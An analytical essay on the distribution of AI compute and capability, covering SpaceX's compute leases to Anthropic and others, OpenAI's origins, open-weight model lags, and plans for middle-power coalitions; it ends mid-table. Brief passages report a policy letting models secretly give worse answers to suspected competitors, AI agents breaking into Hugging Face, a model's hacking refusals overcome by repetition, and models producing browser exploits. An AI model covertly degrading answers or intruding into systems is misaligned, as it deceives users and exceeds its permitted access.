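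Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and that the board does not intend to bring him back. If Dylan Patel was right about Huang's personal motive, Nvidia's next chief executive may not share it. The commercial reasons for financing neoclouds remain, but Nvidia may be more cautious. Tech Trenches' *22 Cents on the Dollar* quotes Colette Kress, the finance chief who is running the company for now, as saying that it is "rigorously evaluating" future investments and guarantees. Nvidia is still committed to the agreements it has signed, but a neocloud planning its next data centre cannot be sure of getting the same terms.

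## AI developers that lease compute to competitors

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, leases compute to AI developers while training its own models to compete with theirs. In February 2026 it took over Musk's AI laboratory, xAI, gaining the Grok models and the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at the older site, Colossus 1, which had more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic also raised its customers' usage limits that day.

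SpaceX published the price two weeks later in the prospectus for its stock offering. It wrote that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, the newer site, and included about 325,000 chips in all, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

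Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips a few weeks later. Reflection AI, an Nvidia-backed start-up training open-weight models, signed a much smaller contract (Axios, *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*). SpaceX and Anthropic then expanded their own agreements several times. According to Anthropic's filings, its payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026 (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*).

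| Customer | Monthly payment at full capacity | Runs until | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | After three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | After fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | After December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | end of 2029 | After three months |

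Customers can avoid paying most of this money by leaving early. The May agreements with Anthropic were worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and the October terms allow for up to $120.5 billion, but both totals apply only if nobody cancels. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors estimated that the original Anthropic and Google contracts committed the two customers to at most about $9 billion of a possible $75 billion. That estimate leaves out the three months before Anthropic could give notice, which would add as much as $3.75 billion.

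Leasing compute has become a large part of SpaceX's business. Its AI division brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 52% of the company's revenue. Of that, $7.02 billion, or 48% of company revenue, came from a category that includes the leases as well as business sales of Grok and the programming assistant Cursor. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) attributes more than half of SpaceX's revenue to renting compute, which is therefore a little too high. Anthropic alone reportedly accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion.

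### Why SpaceX leased to a competitor

Musk attributed the lease to spare capacity. He wrote that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2, and that he was content to lease Colossus 1 after meeting Anthropic's team, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX also called the deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity" in its prospectus, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

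Other evidence supports him. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though weak demand and inefficient use could each explain that. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that connection delays and mismatched chips made it hard to link Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. Anthropic wanted the site mainly for serving customers, which needs much less communication between distant chips than training does.

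The stock offering gave SpaceX a reason to act quickly. It filed confidentially in April and sold shares in June, and the lease let it show investors a well-known customer instead of an expensive, half-empty building. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, quotes an analyst who expected the deal to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, but the price in the prospectus was $15 billion a year.

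Neither explanation fully accounts for the later leases. SpaceX signed with Reflection and expanded Anthropic's contracts after its shares began trading, and much of the added capacity was new. In October its finance chief told investors that new compute was paying for itself in less than a year. SpaceX may have started by renting out chips it could not use, but it now has good reason to add capacity for tenants.

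Some observers also saw a move against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded and was suing at the time. This is a guess about his motives, and the leases to Google and Reflection make sense without that motive. It would be much stronger evidence of the motive if SpaceX refused a higher offer from OpenAI. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects SpaceX to lease to OpenAI as well.

The first lease helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI, whether or not Musk intended it to. Epoch AI's median estimates put Anthropic about 550,000 H100-equivalents behind OpenAI in December 2025. SpaceX's 325,000 chips are H100s or faster models, so they would have closed at least 59% of that gap if nothing else had changed. But the chips came from the company whose laboratory had the least compute of the five large American laboratories in Epoch's estimates, and went to the one with the third most. The lease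 therefore narrowed the gap between the two leading developers and left everyone else further behind.

### Musk's claimed right to take the compute back

Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX had kept the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that harmed humanity. Roytburg noted that the official announcement did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. The exit terms in the prospectus require only 90 days' notice, so a right based on harm would add to SpaceX's power mainly if SpaceX could use it before the fixed periods end in early 2027 or without waiting 90 days.

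Much would depend on who decided what counted as harm. An independent arbitrator could decide, but otherwise Musk probably would. He was due to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the offering, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Three months before the lease, he had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against several groups of people. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept that as a definition of harm.

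The amount of compute at stake is large. Dylan Patel says SpaceX has sold compute for $25 million to $40 million a megawatt. At those prices, $3.1 billion a month would pay for roughly 900 to 1,500 megawatts, or 19 to 30% of the 5,000 megawatts he expects Anthropic to have at the end of 2026. Losing this much would force Anthropic to ration customers' access or slow its research, but it would not stop Anthropic from running a dangerous model on its remaining chips.

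Ninety days is also far too short to build replacement capacity, which Anthropic buys 12 to 18 months ahead. Before the contracts grew to their present size, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If the contracts ended, SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month until it found another tenant. Both companies have the same right to cancel, but it gives SpaceX more power today, while compute is scarce, because SpaceX could probably find another tenant quickly and Anthropic would struggle to find another supplier. If compute became plentiful, Anthropic could leave for a cheaper supplier and SpaceX would be left with unused data centers.

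These leases provide capacity that can be redirected at short notice, which a balancer needs. But Musk's stated reason for wanting it is that SpaceX may need the compute itself. "We might need it back at some point," he wrote in May, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that he described the original agreement as a 180-day lease that let SpaceX reclaim the chips if its own demand grew. If SpaceX took compute from Anthropic to train Grok, it would be acting as a rival, not a balancer.

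### Why the leaders outbid everyone else

Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt of compute, according to Dylan Patel, while a megawatt usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year. It can therefore pay prices that a less successful developer could not afford.

Suppose a landlord auctions one megawatt for a year. A follower could earn $20 million from it and Anthropic could earn $50 million. The follower drops out at $20 million, so Anthropic wins for slightly more and keeps almost $30 million. If OpenAI also bids and could earn $40 million, the price rises to about $40 million and Anthropic keeps about $10 million. The follower gets nothing in either case. Adding a second leader to the auction therefore earns the landlord about $20 million more. With both leaders bidding, the landlord would gain nothing if the follower's top bid rose from $20 million to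 $25 million.

The winner can then use its profit to buy more compute. If Anthropic earns $50 million from a megawatt that cost $13 million, the remaining $37 million would buy nearly three more at the same price. If each megawatt cost $25 million, the profit would buy one more, and at $40 million it would buy only a quarter of one. High rents slow a leader's growth, even though they do not help the follower. Real growth would be slower still, because chips that a laboratory uses for research do not earn money directly.

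SpaceX could charge so much because its chips were already running. Most data-centre companies have to sign tenants before construction to borrow money, and they accept much lower prices. Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in early 2026 they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold, and the company was limiting how much customers could use Claude. It would have lost sales if it had waited for a new building. Dylan Patel expects most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million a megawatt through the end of 2027, so a follower that can plan ahead and get credit may still avoid the highest prices.

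SpaceX's Grok team now has to compete with Anthropic for the company's chips. The New York Times reported in November that Musk had renamed a group chat for hundreds of AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, he asked the engineers to justify their chip use and prioritized revenue per chip over test scores. SpaceX also reportedly disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

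If SpaceX always gave its chips to whoever earned most from them, its own laboratory could eventually stop being a serious competitor. Leasing would then have strengthened a leading developer and removed a trailing one from the competition. Leasing could instead help SpaceX compete, because rent from Anthropic can help pay for chips that SpaceX later uses itself. Its AI division invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter, and Musk said in May that he would never give up on building competitive models. So far, though, the reported cuts suggest that the leases are making it harder for SpaceX's engineers to get compute.

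### What it would cost to favour a follower

A landlord that wanted to balance would have to turn down the best offer. Suppose it has 300 megawatts, about the size of Colossus 1, and can lease them to a leader at $25 million a megawatt or to a follower at $13 million. By choosing the follower, it gives up

300 × ($25 million − $13 million) = $3.6 billion a year.

If the leader would pay $40 million, the cost rises to $8.1 billion. SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, or about $1.7 billion a year at that pace, which is less than even the smaller cost.

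The follower might not be able to afford the rent even with the discount. It would owe $3.9 billion a year, more than twice the $1.8 billion that Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX and many times the annual revenue of Thinking Machines. The landlord might have to lend it the rent or accept shares instead, and would then have a financial reason to keep supporting the follower even if it became the leader.

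The same 300 megawatts would help the follower much more than losing them would hurt the leader. They are only about 6% of the compute that Dylan Patel expects Anthropic to have at the end of 2026, and Anthropic could probably replace some of them by paying more elsewhere. But they exceed the total compute of most leading Chinese laboratories.

Supporting a single training run would be much cheaper. A developer that leased a follower 200 megawatts for two months at the lower price would forgo only about $400 million. That is enough compute for a run like the main one for Mythos. But Dylan Patel estimates that this kind of training takes only about a tenth of a large laboratory's compute. About half goes to experiments that help researchers decide what to train, and the rest serves customers. A follower with compute for one big run but little for experiments might waste it, unless it could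 learn enough from other laboratories' published methods.

### Meta's talks with Anthropic

Meta could become a second AI developer that leases compute to competitors. In May 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told shareholders that Meta could sell cloud services if it built more data centres than it needed. By July, it was reportedly in talks to lease compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). The maximum, an average of $5 billion a year, would pay for 200 megawatts at $25 million a megawatt, or about 385 at $13 million.

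Meta's large advertising business might make it easier for Meta than for SpaceX to deliberately accept lower rent for the sake of a better balance between developers. But Meta planned to invest $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly in AI data centres, and Dylan Patel says it is now borrowing to pay for them. Its shareholders would probably want the highest rent available. Zuckerberg presented leasing as a commercial use for surplus capacity, so any effect on the balance between developers would be a side effect.

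Meta trains models that compete with Anthropic's, but it also uses Claude. Dylan Patel mentions a rumour that Meta once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. Meta might therefore want Anthropic to have enough compute to serve it well, but not enough to leave Meta's own lab behind. Leasing compute to Anthropic would help Anthropic serve Meta, but would also make it more likely that Anthropic pulls ahead.

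Dylan Patel considers Meta and SpaceX the only plausible candidates for third place behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If both leased their uncommitted compute to Anthropic, the largest reserves available to a third contender would strengthen one of the leaders instead. SpaceX could take its compute back with a few months' notice. A fixed two-year lease from Meta would give Anthropic more security, but Meta could not redirect those chips to a trailing developer during that time, even if Anthropic's lead grew.

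## Rival laboratories and open-weight models as counterweights

OpenAI, one of the two leaders that SpaceX and Meta hope to catch, began as an attempt to stop Google from dominating AI. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory in London, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies.

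### A laboratory to check Google

Musk thought DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and that its victory would be very bad news. He co-founded OpenAI, which launched as a non-profit in December 2015. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in draft answers to a magazine's fact checker that many AI agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". This is the kind of balance Waltz described, in which rivals restrain each other without an outside balancer.

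The funder of a new laboratory can be a balancer even when the laboratory itself is a rival that wants to win. Musk wrote in April 2016 that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI, which makes him one of the few people in the industry to have declared a balancing aim. Suppliers also helped OpenAI, for their own reasons. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of compute for $10 million, and The Verge reports that Jensen Huang gave it one of Nvidia's scarce supercomputers.

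OpenAI's founders never planned to share everything. Altman initially proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it in unclear cases. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

### How the need for capital changed OpenAI

Musk told his OpenAI co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He promised to cover whatever others did not give. The company has since said it received less than $45 million from him.

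In 2017 competitive AI research became more expensive. Sutskever explained that a large cluster of chips had previously let Google run more experiments at once, but not much bigger ones, so a university laboratory could still compete. New methods let hundreds of chips work on a single experiment, and he estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000. Although OpenAI had been founded less than two years earlier to prevent concentration, he also wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras.

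OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes an email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could become an AGI dictator. Brockman and Sutskever shared that fear but thought Musk's terms could make Musk himself one.

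OpenAI chose these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so they probably show him at his most demanding. But one also supports his side, since Musk wrote in it that his initial control "will change quickly" and that he wanted about 25% of the influence on an eventual board of 16.

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla. That December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The same month, Sam Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, so OpenAI had been renting compute from the company it was supposed to counter. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

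Microsoft was behind Google in AI and had a commercial reason to support a challenger. After Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Elon Musk's lawsuit alleged that the partnership had undermined OpenAI's mission. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept control and about 26% of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27%.

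Sutskever guessed in 2017 that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. Anthropic now spends nearly that much on compute in a quarter. A new laboratory founded as a counterweight to today's leaders would probably need a backer with Microsoft's resources from the start.

### Why Anthropic and xAI began

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They said they were motivated more by safety than by the balance of power. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe. Amodei also hoped that competitors would copy good safety practices if a successful company adopted them first. He has denied the popular story that the group left because of Microsoft's investment.

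Musk's stated reasons for founding xAI in March 2023 were closer to balancing other laboratories. The next month, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would create a "third option" besides Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. He also said that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because it would find people interesting. But he set up xAI with the kind of control that his OpenAI co-founders had refused him in 2017, and he now holds most of the votes at its parent, SpaceX.

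OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for Google to dominate. In Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, Google DeepMind used about 26% of the compute of the five large American laboratories. Without OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips in the total, its share would have been 49%. This comparison is crude, because if the two companies had not existed, Google or somebody else would have bought many of those chips.

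But the challengers have also become the leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Two challengers and an incumbent are harder for one person to control than Google alone would have been, but they do not help a customer or country that all three refuse to serve. xAI remains a weaker competitor, and its parent leases much of its compute to Anthropic.

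OpenAI's founders expected its non-profit structure to keep it committed to spreading AI, and its 2018 charter promised to assist a safer rival that was close to AGI. Musk expected his own good intentions to have a similar effect. Both commitments depended on people who would later have a strong reason to change them.

### What a company gives away when it publishes weights

A laboratory can also spread capability by publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, adapt it and keep it, even if the laboratory later withdraws it. Most open-weight models do not meet the stricter definition of open source, according to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), because their makers keep the training data or methods private.

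Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. At one byte each, the weights take up 816 gigabytes. Two of Apple's most powerful Mac Studio desktop computers can hold that, since each has up to 512 gigabytes of memory, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 1,632 gigabytes and would not fit.

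A small office could run the model on its own desktop computers, though serving millions of people would still take data centres. Published weights also do not include instructions for training the next version, so customers who build on an open model depend on its maker, or another laboratory, to publish a better one.

The compute needed for that next version is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its much rougher estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index.

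Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, which would explain a factor of only about 1.7 over this period. The estimate for GPT-5 could be far too high, or Kimi could be better at tests than at real work. Another possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A follower that relies on distillation can stay close behind a leader but will struggle to pass it. It would also fall further behind if the leader stopped selling access to its best model.

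### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to May 2026 with the best closed models of the past. On average, the open models were four months behind, slightly more than the three-month average from January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch's method favors open models. Epoch recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. The average gap was eight points on the index, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

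*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines hacking, where a government has most reason to worry about the lag. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

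AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated networks. The hardest one it describes in detail requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Nobody was defending these networks, and AISI regards the result as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

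Newer estimates of the lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found a shorter lag for Moonshot's latest model.

| Source and test | Open-weight model | Lag |
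|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

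Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows until another open model comes out, so the lag on release day is shorter than the average over time.

The real lag is probably longer than most of these numbers. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, on the website LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because some cloud companies run open models in a way that lowers their scores. All the comparisons leave out models that the leaders keep to themselves, which matter most to anyone worried about exclusive access.

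Even an eight-month lead would be short for most purposes. A government that lost access to Claude could use an open model about as good as the version from eight months earlier. That government would be much worse off if AI had begun to speed up AI research, because the leading laboratory might then gain more in eight months than in the previous two years.

### Why companies publish models that cost them so much

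Some companies that release free models, such as Nvidia and Amazon, earn money from the chips people need to run them. Economists call products like these chips and models complements, because when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other.

A free model can also reduce a competitor's income. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annual revenue of more than $65 billion. If customers switched, or demanded lower prices, Anthropic would have less money to outbid others for compute. At present, a megawatt of compute that costs $13 million and earns $50 million yields enough profit to buy nearly three more. If competition from open models halved that revenue, the profit would buy less than one.

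This may be the most important way for open weights to restrain a leader, because it can slow the leader's growth without anyone having to deny the leader chips. It has not visibly worked yet. Anthropic's compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year in the third quarter of 2026, and customers seem willing to pay for models that are a few months ahead.

Meta's policy changes show how much a company's decision to publish its models depends on what it sells. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Meta's Llama models did not hurt its revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. The Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest competitors, to ask Meta's permission to use the model. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure.

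Meta then began to compete more directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it now publishes a model's weights after it has a better model to sell. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, in August and those of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that Zuckerberg has argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few companies. But Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, only days before it released Muse Spark Open, and *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

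Alibaba does much the same. It has published many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's online service. Moonshot and Z.ai have published more of their strongest models. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says companies should open the most advanced capabilities to as many people as possible, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

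Chinese laboratories also have practical reasons to publish their models' weights. Most have too few chips to serve many foreign customers, and some of those customers would not send their data to China. If the weights are public, a cloud company in Europe or America can run the model on its own machines. The laboratory gives up much of the revenue but gains users and influence.

The United States' AI Action Plan of July 2025 called open models strategically valuable because they could become global standards, and other governments are building their own models. TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı* describes Chinese developers as the dominant suppliers of open weights in recent years. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is still about three months behind the best Chinese one. The main alternative to American companies therefore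 currently depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their weights. They could stop if they had enough chips to sell access themselves, or if Beijing decided that China's best models were too valuable to share.

### The case for spreading capability

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that a single group in control of very advanced AI could rule everyone else permanently. He polled his Twitter followers about several possible monopolists, including companies, governments and an international body, and in every case most preferred a ten-year delay in AI to the monopoly. His followers are not typical of the public, but their answers suggest that people who like technology can still prefer delaying AI to concentrating control of it.

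Buterin is less confident than Brockman was that many similar AI systems would keep each other in check. He calls this balance "an inherently unstable equilibrium", based on his experience with Ethereum. Its developers did not want more than half of the network to rely on one program, because a bug in that program could then disrupt the whole network. They persuaded users to switch, and the share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%. He stresses that people had to organise this deliberately and that the market did not do it. Their task was also easier than balancing AI systems would be, because the competing programs were free and did nearly the same thing.

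Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety concerns are leading people to accept a few companies as governors of AI. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its models could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He also thinks researchers would find more mistakes if more of them could study the best systems without joining one of these companies.

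Konwinski wants openness with limits. He proposes a shared research organisation with enough money and compute to work near the frontier, though he accepts that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. This is more modest than publishing every model, and it allows a dangerous model to be kept private.

### Misuse, and what defenders of open weights reply

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with copies that others run. AISI adds that people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. This was rarely necessary in AISI's tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

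According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers have already used GLM-5.3 to attack the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. The model produced working attacks for six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

Defenders can also use open-weight models. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as criminals can.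 Hugging Face also has skilled engineers, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital would do.

Closed models may not be an option for the hospital either. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* points out that American companies limit their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations, and argues that most countries can realistically build their defences only on open models. This is the strongest reply for a reader concerned about concentration, because it means restricting dangerous models also lets a few companies decide who can defend themselves.

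Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, says that open models have already made it pointless to argue about restricting closed ones. The evidence does not support this yet. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. If open models are four to seven months behind, the companies and governments with early access have that long to fix weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model without restrictions. A shorter lag would give followers a better alternative to the leaders but leave defenders less time.

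The risk a release adds depends on what others have already published. The first laboratory to publish a model at a new level of hacking ability gives attackers something they could not get before, and it also gives the most help to laboratories trying to catch up. A later release at the same level changes little for either group. For example, Amazon Ergo was well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro when Ergo came out, so it probably matters most to customers who want an open model but will not use a Chinese one.

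## Coalitions of states outside the lead

Most governments depend on AI that another country can switch off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order.

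The states outside the lead are mostly middle powers, which have real resources but lead in neither AI nor military strength. They could pool their money to build a frontier model. They could bargain for access, using the machines and parts that American AI companies need as leverage. Or they could try to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

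### Building a third source of frontier AI

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint programme for "bridge powers". Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries could split that cost and each pay to run the model for its own people.

Compute is the input these countries lack most. The blueprint uses a database of known chip clusters to count about 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The database is far from complete, since these counts add up to less than a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates was running worldwide two months later. But in the database, the United States has nearly 14 times as much compute as the rest of the G7, which gives some idea of the gap.

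To narrow the gap, the plan relies mainly on five European "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each, opening by 2027. That date has already slipped. The European Commission opened its tender only on 30 July 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first sites to operate until about mid-2028. The tender offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend more than $700 billion between them in 2026, much of it on AI. At that rate, they spend as much as the whole European programme in about 18 days.

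The blueprint is more optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes French and Canadian researchers now working in California, so it shows how many people a coalition could try to recruit, not how many would come. On data, the blueprint notes that most training material is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to write and check examples, and members could share that cost.

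The projected costs have aged badly. The authors extended past growth rates of 2.4-fold a year for the leading training run and 1.9-fold for the leading cluster of chips:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

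Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Two quarters of such spending would about equal the cost of the cluster projected for 2028, although the comparison is rough because Anthropic's spending is mostly rent and the cluster's cost is a purchase price. The paper warned that its method was unreliable, and its notes list higher forecasts, including one of clusters worth hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

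Abecassis and colleagues do not think the coalition has to match American spending. They want it to bet on better algorithms and on reliability, which they think the market undersupplies even though hospitals and banks value it. They note that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money. The hope is reasonable, but a laboratory with ten times the compute can also run ten times as many experiments to find the same algorithms.

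### Leicht's price for a serious attempt

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote his plan just after the June order. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, assumes that frontier AI will decide which states stay sovereign and that no ally can rely on Washington for it. If both are true, he thinks middle powers need a frontier laboratory of their own, and he estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years. His items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

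| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
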